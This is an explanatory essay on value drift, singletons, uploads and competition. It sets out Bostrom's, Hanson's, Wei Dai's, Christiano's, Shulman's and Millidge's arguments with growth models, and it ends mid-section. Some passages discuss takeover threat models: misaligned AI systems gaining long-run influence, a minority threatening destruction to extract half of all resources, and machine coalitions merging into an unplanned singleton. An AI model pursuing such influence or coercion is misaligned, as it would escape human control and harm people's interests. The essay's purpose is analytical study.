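# Is the world already on an irreversible course of value drift, and would it take a singleton to correct it?

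## The question, its terms and its origin

Value drift is change over time in the values that guide a society. For example, each generation might raise children who care about slightly different things from their parents. One generation gives a little less weight to honour, the next gives a little more to comfort, and a later one treats as normal a way of life that its great-grandparents would have found repellent. Each step is small and most of the people who take it approve of it, but nobody chooses the combined result. After fifty generations, the society may pursue ends that its founders would have thought worthless, even without a conquest or catastrophe.

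Some writers hold that competition and unguided cultural change are already carrying civilisation away from anything present people would value, and that only a "singleton", a single decision-making power for the whole world, could stop it. Others reply that the change is harmless, that people can correct it by lesser means, or that a singleton would do more damage than the drift. A related dispute concerns uploads, which are human minds running as software. A society of uploads might find it harder than present humans do to agree on restraint, or easier, or equally hard.

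### What drifts, and from what

The value drift in dispute is that of humanity in aggregate and not necessarily that of any individual, as Wei Dai (2013) specified in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*. Aggregate values can change even if no individual's do. Suppose that people who spend part of their income on art, leisure and friendship own 99 per cent of a society's wealth, that people who reinvest everything own the remaining 1 per cent, and that the ratio of the reinvestors' wealth to everyone else's rises by 1 per cent a year. After about 460 years the two groups are equally rich, and after about 920 the reinvestors own 99 per cent. The society then puts its resources to different ends, although nobody has been converted.

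A little notation separates the two processes. Let *w* stand for a group's share of influence and *v* for the weight that the group gives to some end, such as leisure. The weight that the society as a whole gives to leisure is the sum of *w* × *v* over all groups, and its change between two dates has two parts:

change in the total = Σ (change in *w*) × (old *v*) + Σ (new *w*) × (change in *v*)

The first sum captures shifts in influence between groups whose values do not change. The second captures people changing their minds, or children in a group growing up with different values from their parents. In the example of the reinvestors, the second sum is always zero. Real societies have no agreed scale for either quantity, so the formula can classify the causes of change but cannot measure them.

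Changed behaviour is weaker evidence of value drift than it may seem. In *On Value Drift*, the economist Robin Hanson treats what happens in any region of the world as the result of what the actors there prefer, how much power each has, and what constraints they face. When only the constraints change, people act differently even though their values stay the same. For example, parents who stop sending their children to work in the fields once they can afford to may have loved them just as much before.

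Drift also has to be measured against some set of reference values, and the amount of drift depends on which set is chosen. In *Value Deathism*, a post of about 2010 on the discussion forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov warned of a future that no longer follows "our values", and a commenter asked which values those were. They might be the values of modern, educated Westerners, or they might be a core common to all civilisations so far, such as contempt for a man who stabs the person who has just saved his life. Values have drifted a great deal between ancient Greece and the present on the first reading, but perhaps very little on the second. The commenter thought both sets of values were too fuzzy to state exactly.

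A further candidate is whatever present people would value if they knew more and thought for longer. Another commenter on the same post came close to this, saying that he wanted future decisions to rest with those who had seen what the future was like and had learned from it. On that standard, some changes in what people value would bring them closer to the reference values. But nobody can inspect such values directly, so a disagreement about whether society has drifted may actually be about where reflection would have led.

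### Three causes of changing values

Values can change through reflection, when people learn or think something that gives them reason to revise what they care about. A commenter replying to Nesov gave the example of lending at interest, which our ancestors condemned, and believed that they would relent if they could see how loans work in a modern economy. In much of what looks like a change of values, people keep what they value for its own sake and correct their beliefs about what serves it.

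Selection is the process by which values gain a larger share of influence because their holders reproduce, persuade or accumulate resources faster. It can happen without anyone being convinced of anything. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose members oppose all birth control and see many children as a divine blessing. Citing a 1953 study, he gives their average as nine children per woman. A value that leads to such large families spreads if the children keep it, whether or not it makes anyone's life better.

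Drift can also be undirected, meaning that values or influence change without good reasons or competitive advantage behind the movement. Hanson lists several forms: random shifts in who has power, complex changes inside individual minds, and changes that people in a culture undergo together. He later gave the name "cultural drift" to changes in shared norms that selection does not constrain and that therefore tend to become maladaptive. In *On Value Drift* he says the historical record looks like a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction. Steps in a random walk partly cancel, so the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. After a hundred equal steps, that distance is about ten step-lengths, while steady selection in one direction would cover the full hundred. The random walk is slower, but Hanson stresses that it has no obvious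 limit. The pattern is his impression of history, and he offers no measurements to support it.

The remedy depends on the cause. If reflection is causing the drift, many people would want no remedy at all. If selection is causing it, fixing everyone's values in place will not help. Hanson argues that even if artificial minds were built so that nothing could alter their values, the mix of values in their society would still shift as some minds gained influence over others. In the notation above, protecting the values inside each mind removes the second sum but not the first.

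The causes of value change are hard to tell apart in practice. People who look back over the centuries will usually see history moving toward their own opinions, and may credit reflection. But they would see the same pattern if values had changed at random, because they would be judging the past by the values those changes had produced.

### Singletons

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

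A world government is only one possible singleton, and it would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth, because it would still have rivals. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing else could thwart its plans. *The Future of Human Evolution* adds a stable alliance of leading powers.

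Bostrom's most abstract example of a singleton is a self-enforcing moral code. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can check on one another, holdouts have a selfish reason to join, and the code may become universal. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate action across world society, Bostrom counts it as a singleton, even though it has no ruler. He adds that a singleton could contain many kinds of people with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does, and that a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

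These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would do better if all held back but each party gains by pressing ahead. An arms race is the standard example. Bostrom's case for a singleton is that competition between independent powers is also such a problem, because a power that protects worthwhile but unproductive ways of living falls behind those that do not.

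Because the definition is so broad, the thesis is more modest than it sounds. The claim that only a singleton could correct value drift rules out purely local action and agreements that nobody enforces, but not a treaty system strong enough to bind every power permanently, since that system would itself be a singleton. A singleton would not necessarily correct anything, either. Bostrom allows that one could form because all advanced cultures converge on the same values, and they might converge on values that present people would hate. A bad singleton would also lack the usual checks on a bad state, because no better-run neighbour could overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers.

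### Uploads

An upload is a human mind that runs as software by emulating a scanned brain. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) described how researchers might make one without understanding how thought works. They would first learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, well enough to predict how each changes state in response to its inputs. They would then record the state and connections of every unit in a particular brain and run the whole model on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole should respond to the world as the original brain did. Hanson likened this to porting a program to a new machine, which requires knowing the language but not the program. In Bostrom's account of the laboratory work, researchers freeze the brain, slice it and scan the slices, and software then reconstructs a three-dimensional map of the neurons and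 the strengths of their connections. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain.

Uploads matter to this dispute because software is easy to copy. Hanson argued that Darwinian change in human values is now too slow to keep up with a changing world, since the few centuries of rising wealth span only about a dozen human generations. A copied upload needs no childhood or training, so the limits on reproduction become economic and political. Selection among values could then become a powerful force again. Hanson later called uploads emulations, or "ems".

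### Four claims and a comparison

The thesis that the world is on an irreversible course which only a singleton could correct combines four claims:

1. The values that steer the world are moving now.
2. The movement is bad, judged by the reference values.
3. Ordinary means, such as persuasion, education, national law and treaties that states can leave, cannot reverse it.
4. Only a singleton could correct it.

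Hardly anyone in the debate accepts or rejects all four. Bostrom says there is no strong reason either for or against assuming that evolution leads somewhere terrible by default, but he argues that if it does, a singleton is the only remedy. That argument could be sound even if values were not drifting at all. Hanson is more confident that they are drifting, and expects the drift to speed up as social change in general does. But he calls world government "too hard and dangerous for now", and counts value drift among the things people cannot currently change.

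People who agree that values are drifting disagree about whether this is bad. Nesov holds that a future that reaches alien values gradually is as great a loss as one that reaches them overnight, and that the difficulty of preventing the loss does not make it acceptable. He was answering the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had observed that human values have always evolved, and Hanson, who had said it is "ok (if not ideal)" for descendants to differ from us as we differ from our ancestors. In *On Value Drift*, Hanson argues that the answer depends on who is judging. Someone has little to fear from drift if she cares little about the far future, or if her concern for other people's values falls only slowly as those values grow more distant from her own.

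The claim that value drift is irreversible may mean that a society can't return to its earlier values, or that it no longer wants to because they look worse by the standards of its new ones. Wei Dai doubts that humanity as a whole is strategic enough to act before much of the drift has happened, or before space colonisation makes a singleton unachievable. If he is right, the failure of ordinary means to correct the drift doesn't show that a singleton will correct it.

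In the same thread, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to the claim that only a singleton could correct value drift. He called singletons and value drift "mostly orthogonal" because he thought the difficulty lay in faithfully passing on values that are hard to write down. He and Wei Dai were partly talking about different kinds of drift, which Wei Dai tried to clear up with his remark about humanity in aggregate. Christiano then granted that a singleton could help as it could with any dangerous technology, by blocking its adoption, but he thought this was far from showing that nothing else could help.

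The question about uploads is separate from the four claims and concerns how uploads would compare with present humans. Hanson, in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, expects much stronger selection among digital minds, which would put those who show restraint at a greater disadvantage. Uploads could be worse off than present humans in that respect but better off in another, because copies of one person might trust each other more easily than strangers do. However, Hanson guessed in 1994 that some families of copies would be very loyal and others would fight constantly.

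### Origins of the debate

The worry that survival and self-chosen values may conflict predates any link to a singleton. In a May 2000 e-mail headed *Re: Moravec article available*, Hanson quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec on what immortal beings would face: "in the long run, survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing." Six years earlier, Hanson had predicted in an article on uploads in the magazine *Extropy* that selection would reshape human values.

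Bostrom circulated a draft of *The Future of Human Evolution* in May 2001 and published the paper in 2004. In it, he cites Hanson on the economics of uploading and thanks Hanson and Wei Dai for comments. He first published his remarks on singletons in 2002 and published a fuller note in a journal in 2006.

Nesov's LessWrong post of about 2010 was about whether anyone should be content with drifting values, and it hardly mentioned singletons. Wei Dai's 2013 post on the site began with whether a small team could ever be confident enough in its philosophy to build a safe superintelligence. He turned to value drift only after Christiano proposed a more gradual route. Wei Dai replied that, if AI did not improve itself in a sudden leap, the main problem would be value drift caused by competition, which only a singleton could prevent. He was not sure that the argument was original and thought he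 might have read it in Bostrom. However, Bostrom had left open whether competition was leading to a bad outcome, while Wei Dai predicted that it would.

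## The argument that only a singleton can stop value drift

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* makes the most developed case for a singleton. Bostrom argues that unregulated competition might remove everything people value and that, if so, only a singleton could prevent it.

### Why past progress is no guarantee

Bostrom starts with what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. Evolution has led from simple replicators to creatures with consciousness, language and reason, and the last few centuries have brought longer lives and far more wealth. On this view, that record is a good reason to expect that biological, cultural and technological evolution will keep leading somewhere desirable.

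The first of his two objections is that the progress so far may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life began, it died out before anyone evolved who could think about the matter. The thinkers on the remaining planets would all look back on an unbroken history of success. People on Earth would see the same history whether the odds had been good or terrible, so they can't infer the odds from it.

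The rest of the paper is about the second objection, that the trend might still turn bad later even if the rise of intelligent life was almost inevitable. Bostrom asks whether life could keep becoming more complex and more intelligent while losing everything worth having. He sets aside sudden catastrophes and futures in which life becomes simpler.

### Two futures with nobody to enjoy them

In the first of Bostrom's scenarios, the "Mindless Outsourcers", some people become uploads and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate single faculties of these minds, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to faculties taken from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, which creates pressure to standardise. An upload that does its own accounts competes with one that rents an arithmetic module. Later, uploads can also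 rent modules that put their thoughts into words, and then modules that read their goals and make their decisions. Uploads that keep doing these tasks themselves may enjoy the work, but they are less efficient and lose ground over time.

Bostrom accepts that the process might stop before minds split into separate modules. An arithmetic module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to expect this. The human design may be best only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy their parts at will or send large amounts of information directly to other brains.

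If human-like minds lost their place, society could contain structures far more intricate than any today and yet include nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom compares these structures to companies and states, which are very complex. Most people assume that companies and states have no consciousness of their own, and value them only for what they do for human beings. Bostrom does not object to machines as such, and would count a conscious machine as somebody whose welfare matters.

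In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", consciousness survives, but almost nothing worth experiencing does. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, friendship and sport because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different economy, the most successful workers might be those who do nothing but dull, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

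Bostrom argues that the present world, in which incomes have risen and many people have time for hobbies, is a poor guide to how plausible either scenario is, because human desires are not adapted to present conditions. Someone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity, but very few people do. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Average incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population, which depends on people wanting few children and on children taking about 15 years to mature. Selection could eventually make people want more children, and uploads, which can copy themselves almost instantly, would remove the delay. Unless society limited reproduction, incomes could then fall to subsistence.

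Art and play are older than modern wealth, however, so something else must explain them. One explanation from evolutionary biology is that they are hard-to-fake signals. Only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail, and perhaps only a clever person can make a whole room laugh. If so, such behaviour might survive in any society whose members need to judge one another.

Bostrom doubts that the need to signal one's qualities would be enough to preserve activities such as humor. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce without sex. Agents might also find more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would not need to judge it by its humor. Some costly signals are worthless in themselves. For example, the Kwakiutl chiefs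 of the American Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying large amounts of their wealth.

These points show that the scenarios are possible but not that they are likely. Bostrom doesn't estimate how much efficiency a mind would lose by staying whole or taking time off, and nobody has been able to measure it because the modules and the market for them don't exist.

### The arithmetic of falling behind

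Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those who keep their consciousness and pursue worthwhile activities for their own sake. They compete with fitness-maximizing agents, who give up whatever does not help them to multiply or gain resources. The eudaemonic agents could lose by running out of resources and dying out, as usually happens when one species displaces another. They could also lose while living on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, if their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks toward zero.

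Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the fitness-maximizing agents would be using space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. Strict property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already owned, but the fitness-maximizing agents would be faster and reach most of the unclaimed resources first.

A simple model extends the earlier example of the reinvestors to any pair of growth rates. Suppose that the influence of the eudaemonic group grows at a continuous rate *r*₁ and that of the fitness-maximizing group at a rate *r*₂. Let *R* be the second group's influence divided by the first's. Then after *t* years

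*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × e^((*r*₂ − *r*₁)*t*)

How fast *R* grows depends only on the gap between the two growth rates. Suppose the fitness-maximizing group starts with 1 per cent of all influence, so that *R*(0) is 1/99, and grows at 2.5 per cent a year while the other group grows at 2.0 per cent. The groups have equal influence when the exponential factor reaches 99, which takes ln 99 / 0.005 years, or about 919 years. After the same time again, the fitness-maximizing group holds 99 per cent of all influence.

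| Gap in growth rates (percentage points a year) | Years from 1% of influence to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 919 |
| 0.5 | 919 | 1,838 |
| 0.1 | 4,595 | 9,190 |
| 0.01 | 45,951 | 91,902 |
| 0 | never | never |

Even a very small gap in growth rates eventually lets the faster-growing group dominate, but at today's pace of growth this would take a long time. If a country with half of the world's influence grew at 2 per cent a year while everyone else grew at 2.5 per cent, it would still have about 38 per cent after a century. Bostrom's warning that the long run "may actually be quite short" therefore depends on faster growth. If both rates were a hundred times higher, at 200 and 250 per cent a year compounded continuously, a faster-growing group that began with 1 per cent of the world's influence would draw level with the rest in about nine years.

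Bostrom's two ways of losing also differ greatly in the model. In the 919 years the rivals take to catch up, the eudaemonic group becomes almost a hundred million times richer than it was at the start, so its members might reasonably doubt that they had lost anything. But such growth cannot last because, as Bostrom notes, even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only at a rate proportional to the square of time. Once all resources are claimed, one group can gain only what the other loses, whether through sale, persuasion or theft.

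This model's result depends mainly on the assumptions that the gap is constant, nobody changes sides, and the larger group never interferes with the smaller one. Much of the dispute over Bostrom's argument is about whether these assumptions would hold.

### Why smaller remedies fail

An obvious remedy is to stop fitness-maximizing agents from arising. Bostrom thinks that advanced societies could prevent random copying errors almost completely. They could compare an upload with its original several times before running it, and they could encrypt a self-copying machine so that any accidental change would destroy it.

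But agents also change by growing up, learning, enhancing their abilities and encountering new ideas. Nobody could foresee every effect of these changes, and a society that banned them all would be completely static, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would surely make many copies of themselves and give up their leisure if this increased their numbers. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

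Values can also shift in the opposite direction. In the example above, suppose that 0.5 per cent of the fitness-maximizing group's wealth passes each year to heirs who would rather enjoy it. The group's own growth then falls to 2.0 per cent, which eliminates its advantage. Over a thirty-year generation, the transfers amount to about 14 per cent of the group's wealth, a reasonable guess for how much would go to children who don't share their parents' drive to accumulate. Bostrom allows for such movement, and says that an equal flow in this direction would be needed to offset losses from the eudaemonic side. Human families may provide that flow. Uploads that copied themselves exactly would have no such heirs, so the flow might stop just when growth became fast.

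Another possibility is to leave the matter to the market. People who value leisure and art can pay for them, and we don't normally think the state must tax investment to protect consumption. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would work. First, powerful fitness-maximizing agents might steal from the others or get laws passed in their favour. Second, the eudaemonic agents' values might change. Third, the survival of worthwhile lives into the far future is a public good. A million people might all want it, but each would see that their own contribution made almost no difference and would spend the money on something else.

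This leaves the option of changing which traits succeed, for instance by taxing some ways of living and subsidising others. A single country could do that within its borders, but unless the policy happened to maximise the country's total output, countries without such a policy would grow faster. Selection among countries would then replace the selection that the country had suppressed among its citizens. The country would become marginal, disappear or drop the policy. Its leaders might foresee this and drop the policy early.

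Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could stop value drift, because a singleton has no competitors and can survive being less productive than it might be. He considers one way eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning for it. In a general war for resources, some of them might join the winning side and bargain for permanent protection, if agents could make permanently binding commitments. But the winning alliance would then have to be stable, free of rivals and able to enforce its laws, which would make it a singleton. Bostrom thinks it would be better to create a singleton directly and avoid the war.

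The argument is sound if protecting worthwhile lives slows a country's growth. Otherwise the protective country does not fall behind, and the argument gives no reason to create a world authority. Even if growth does slow, Bostrom does not recommend building a singleton now, because a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### Wei Dai's version

In the 2013 thread under *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Wei Dai reached the same conclusion but argued that people fall behind because they are careful, whereas Bostrom's eudaemonic agents fall behind because they spend time and resources on things that don't help them grow.

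He was thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the full range of human intellectual abilities. People who want such machines to act on their behalf have to convey their values to them, and some values are much harder to convey than others. People who want to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, or who want to maximise complexity, may think their goal is easy to write down. They can use a new kind of machine immediately, while people with more complicated values have to wait until they know how to convey them. Wei Dai added that people who only want a quick reward, such as academic fame, have no reason to wait either, because they aren't trying to pass on any values.

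Wei Dai expected careful groups to lose influence in this way repeatedly. He supposed that AGI would advance in spurts, each with a new design, and that much of the safety work for a design could not begin until the design existed. At every spurt, careful groups would stop to do that work while others went ahead. Because software is easily copied, even a short delay could greatly reduce their relative influence. Suppose a fast group starts with 1 per cent of the total influence and a careful group has the rest. If the ratio of the fast group's influence to the careful group's rises by 10 per cent at each spurt, the fast group overtakes the careful one at the 49th spurt. If the ratio doubles each time, it does so at the seventh.

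Secure property rights would not prevent this. Wei Dai argued that even if the careful kept everything they already owned on Earth, most new wealth would go to uncontrolled machines and machines with simple values. The careful would then lose in the second way Bostrom described.

Christiano had called singletons and value drift "mostly orthogonal". He at first took Wei Dai to mean that nobody could stay in control of AGI. He objected that this argument was far too broad, since it could also have been used to call for a singleton before progress in biology or physics, or before the first conventional explosives.

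Christiano also asked what evidence there was, beyond intuition and a few unrepresentative examples, that the safety problems were too hard to solve in time. He was inclined to welcome anything that brought serious safety work forward by twice as much as it did AI. Wei Dai replied that Christiano had misunderstood his argument, which was about a race between careful and hasty developers. Each new design would need its own safety work, so careful developers would still have to pause even if they started early. He asked Christiano to describe a future in which people like the two of them kept a large share of the universe just by starting sooner.

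The history of explosives and biology is not conclusive, because those technologies could not copy themselves or hold property. Wei Dai also did not show that the delays would be long enough to matter or that they would continue indefinitely. If safety methods carried over from one design to the next, each delay would be shorter than the last and the total loss might be small.

### Whether good values slow growth

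Bostrom's and Wei Dai's arguments both require the gap between the two growth rates to be positive and to stay positive. If *r*₂ equals *r*₁, the exponent in the model is zero and *R* never changes, so a group that begins with a 1 per cent share still has 1 per cent after a million years. If there is a gap that later closes, *R* changes only while the gap lasts. A gap of half a percentage point that lasts for a century raises a 1 per cent share to about 1.6 per cent, and the share then stays at that level.

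In a September 2012 blog post, "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading", Carl Shulman argued that the gap could be almost exactly zero. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand. He reasoned that the Eudaimonians could behave exactly like the Locusts until they had reached the most distant reachable galaxies, and then turn to making happy lives.

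Carrying their values would still slow the Eudaimonians slightly. Each civilisation would send out probes that travel to a star, build more probes there and launch them at further stars. A probe would need an artificial mind, star maps and a large store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data. Shulman supposed that an instruction to create happy lives later on, or simply to obey later orders, might add a billionth to this data. Since the data would be a small part of the probe's mass, he suggested that the instruction might slow the journey by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, far less than the differences due to chance. These figures are only illustrations, but they could be wrong by a factor of a million without changing the result.

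If the two civilisations competed forever, even a tiny handicap would be decisive. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than nearer ones, so only those within a few billion light-years are reachable. Selection between the civilisations therefore has limited time to work.

Commenters on the post questioned Shulman's assumptions. One agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share of the resources, but said this takes great foresight and self-control. It may be easier to build patience into a machine than to find it in a person. Another doubted that settlers could ever stop competing, since they might have to use all their resources on defence. Shulman answered that the distances between stars are very large, and that settlers under threat could at least use up their resources quickly on something worthwhile. The same commenter asked why anyone would pay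 for probes that carry happiness and bring the sender no profit. Shulman thought it would be easier to raise support for these than for probes that only spread.

He answers Bostrom better than he answers Wei Dai. He shows that valuing a worthwhile life need not slow anyone down, as long as they can postpone living it. But the Eudaimonians must already know how to write their values into a machine, or how to make it reliably obey later orders. Wei Dai's careful people are late because they are still working on that problem.

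*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) gives a more general form of the idea. In his example, AI systems with values that people don't share control 1 per cent of resources and humans control the other 99. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much, and that the humans can decide later what to use their influence for. If the assumption holds, the humans can divide into 99 groups that each do as well as the AI, and by symmetry they should expect to keep 99 per cent. Christiano credits this step to Jessica Taylor. In the growth model, the assumption makes the two rates equal.

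Christiano thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation to reason from, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people might know how to build clever machines but not machines that serve them. Other failures depend on the values themselves. It may be easier to persuade people of a simple ideology than of a subtle one, a point he credits to Wei Dai. Agents who don't mind risking the destruction of the world can take gambles that others will not. A minority with 1 per cent of resources might also threaten to destroy everything unless it received half, and the majority could not copy that threat. If the threat worked, the ratio in the growth model would jump from 1/99 to 1 without any difference in growth.

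People also want things besides influence over the distant future, and this is the failure closest to Bostrom's worry. Suppose the AI owns 1 per cent of the wealth and invests all of it in the long run, while the humans invest only a tenth of theirs. The AI then accounts for about 9 per cent of the total investment. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss and adds that a majority might recover some of it by taxing savers. In the comments, Wei Dai called this too glib, because people might conclude after reflection that they should have cared much more about the long run, and then even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the future's potential value.

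Christiano also observes that a large majority can either copy a minority's methods or stop the minority from doing something harmful. The second option contradicts the model's assumption that the larger group never interferes. It remains an open question whether the majority would have to become a singleton to keep interfering.

The plan to compete now and enjoy the proceeds later has a deeper problem. It works only if the people who carry it out still have their original values when the time comes to spend. Over long periods they will have to alter and copy themselves and design successors, checking at each step that their values have survived. Agents who are content with any powerful successor can skip these checks and try bolder designs, which gives them an advantage even over rivals who are equally clever and patient.

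People already face this choice on a small scale. Some give to charity while young because they fear they will not want to later, and some devout people avoid books that might weaken their faith. Both give something up to stay the same. Countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, but the colonies spread the parent country's language and institutions further than a more cautious country could have spread its own. The most powerful societies today are also not the ones that police their members' beliefs most strictly, though this is weak evidence because strict and permissive societies differ in many other ways.

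If checking for value drift does put agents at a competitive disadvantage, it does so for anyone who wants a fixed set of values to last. A machine that cared only about making paperclips would have to inspect its successors just as carefully as the Eudaimonians would. Selection would then work against fanatics as well as careful humanists, and would favour agents who don't much mind what comes after them. For people who want their own values to last, this is hardly better than Bostrom's outcome, although the universe would be less likely to end up devoted to a single pointless goal. The size of the disadvantage is unknown. Checking may be easy for digital minds because they can compare copies exactly, or hard because they can redesign themselves far more radically than any human can.

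### Whether competition can produce good values

In the replies so far, competition is at best neutral toward what people value. In a December 2025 keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) went further and argued that competition created those values. He was discussing a future with many competing AI systems and no singleton, in which machines copy themselves until resources run short. Writers who fear this future expect every value except the drive to multiply to disappear. Millidge replied that living things have always competed under such conditions, and that competition could not have produced human beings if it destroyed everything but that drive.

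He began with plankton, which live in an almost uniform ocean and compete intensely for sunlight, yet no single species has replaced all the others. An organism has limited energy, so being better at one thing usually means being worse at another. Each species also creates opportunities for others that feed on it or live alongside it. Most importantly, when one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

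In the growth model, the fitness-maximizing group keeps the same growth advantage however large it becomes. If that advantage instead fell as the group's share rose, reaching zero at 30 per cent, the share would climb to 30 per cent and stop. Some of what people value could then survive without a singleton and without growing as fast as its rivals did at the start.

The example of plankton does not answer Bostrom's argument, however, because he had already supposed that life would become more complex and varied. The society of his Mindless Outsourcers contains many kinds of structure, but no one in it is conscious. An ecosystem that stays diverse may also have no conscious beings in it.

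Millidge's other argument deals with this more directly. Groups whose members cooperate usually beat individuals who fight alone, so competition favours cooperation. Cooperation needs protection against cheats, and much of what people call morality provides it. Affection and friendship bind allies, anger drives people to punish those who break agreements, and ideals such as justice and duty lead each generation to do its part. On this account, kindness persists because it is advantageous. In the growth model's terms, people with such values would grow at least as fast as people without them.

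Millidge listed the conditions he thinks made this possible. The agents must have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must be able to gain from trade and communicate well enough to arrange it. They must meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. Cheating must be possible, or they would not need values that guard against it. And the agents must lack the computing power to work out in every case whether cheating would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules, such as not stealing.

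He did not claim that AI systems would meet these conditions. One system might be far stronger than the rest. If machines could read one another's thoughts, deception might become impossible, and the values that protect people from it would have no purpose. Two machines with one goal each, such as making paperclips and making staplers, would have less to trade than two people with many interests. Machines might merge instead of bargaining. A sufficiently powerful machine might calculate at every opportunity whether to betray an ally, and might never do so, without having anything that a moral philosopher would recognise as a value.

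In the published discussion of the talk, several commenters thought it proved less than it seemed to. One argued that evolution could have solved the same problems with very different instincts, and that tool-using omnivores might have had social drives as unlike human ones as a crab's leg is unlike a mouse's. Another accepted that a society of machines might develop trust, reputation and even something like affection, but saw no reason to expect the machines to extend this to humans or to be conscious. This commenter compared them to companies, which have reputations and keep agreements, though a world containing only companies would be dead. Bostrom makes a very similar comparison.

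A third commenter distinguished between caring about a friend and acting like a friend because it is useful. A child who can't drive learns to ask its parents for lifts, and drops the habit once it no longer helps. Similarly, an agent that cooperates only for its own benefit will abandon its allies when cooperating stops benefiting it. Evolution gave humans real attachments that outlast their usefulness, but a machine that plans well doesn't need them, because it can work out when to cooperate. If that is right, competition among such machines could leave them acting like friends without caring about each other.

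Another participant asked how humans had treated weaker species. This is a hard case for Millidge, because cooperation among humans of roughly equal power has done little for animals that cannot take part. Someone defending the talk conceded that competition does not always produce good results, and that cooperation might be common without including humans. They claimed only that competition had produced good results in human evolution. That claim is much weaker, but it is still evidence against the view that competition must destroy whatever people value.

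Millidge also doubted that a world of many competing minds would stay that way. Human empires have stopped growing largely because rulers could not trust their generals and officials. A machine could send out copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them, so coalitions of machines might grow far larger than any empire. Joining the largest coalition might become more attractive than staying out, and the process could end in a singleton that nobody had planned. Millidge hoped that its values would be a compromise among the minds that had joined, because few would join a coalition that offered them nothing. A commenter pointed out that the terms would depend on bargaining power. If a mind with 1 per cent of the power merged with one that wanted only paperclips, the combined mind might give 1 per cent of its concern to the smaller mind's goals.

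## The argument that modern culture is already drifting off course

Bostrom and Wei Dai expect competition to select against what people value. Hanson, by contrast, thinks competition between whole cultures has nearly stopped, and that as a result shared norms are already drifting away from any that could sustain a society.

### From value drift to cultural drift

In *On Value Drift*, Hanson names three influences on values besides competition and the undirected drift of power, minds and cultures. Inertia slows change where important institutions depend on existing values. Growth gives civilisation more influence over its surroundings. Context covers the conditions on which the other influences depend, such as technology and wealth.

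Only inertia holds values in place. Hanson expects them to drift at the pace of social change, which has sped up mostly in a few sudden jumps, when human culture, farming and industry arrived. Values might therefore drift at the familiar pace for a long time and then much faster. Hanson suggests that people in the past died before values had changed enough to bother them greatly, and that people who live longer may see much more change.

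The essay measures the random walk of past values only by its distance from the observer's own values. Hanson's later argument about cultural drift adds a different test: whether a culture's norms help it to last. Values can fail one test and pass the other. The values of Bostrom's fitness-maximizing agents would be far from the reference values but perfectly adaptive. A society could also become maladaptive without changing its values, because its surroundings had changed. Proving cultural drift would therefore not by itself prove value drift.

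### How cultures stay adapted

By early 2025, Hanson had posted *Our Big Oops* and was comparing a culture to a car. A car stays on the road if it isn't going too fast for the bends and the driver sees and steers well enough. Cultures stay adapted in a similar way. People copy one another's behaviour, so groups come to differ in their norms. Groups with harmful norms shrink or lose out to their neighbours, and better norms spread. This works only if there is enough variety among groups, and enough selection between them, to keep up with changes in their surroundings and with changes in their norms that happen for unrelated reasons.

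Hanson thinks these conditions held three hundred years ago. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them largely independent and reluctant to change. War, famine and disease often struck them, and neighbours soon replaced a culture whose norms had gone wrong. The world's population doubled only about once in a thousand years, so old customs stayed useful.

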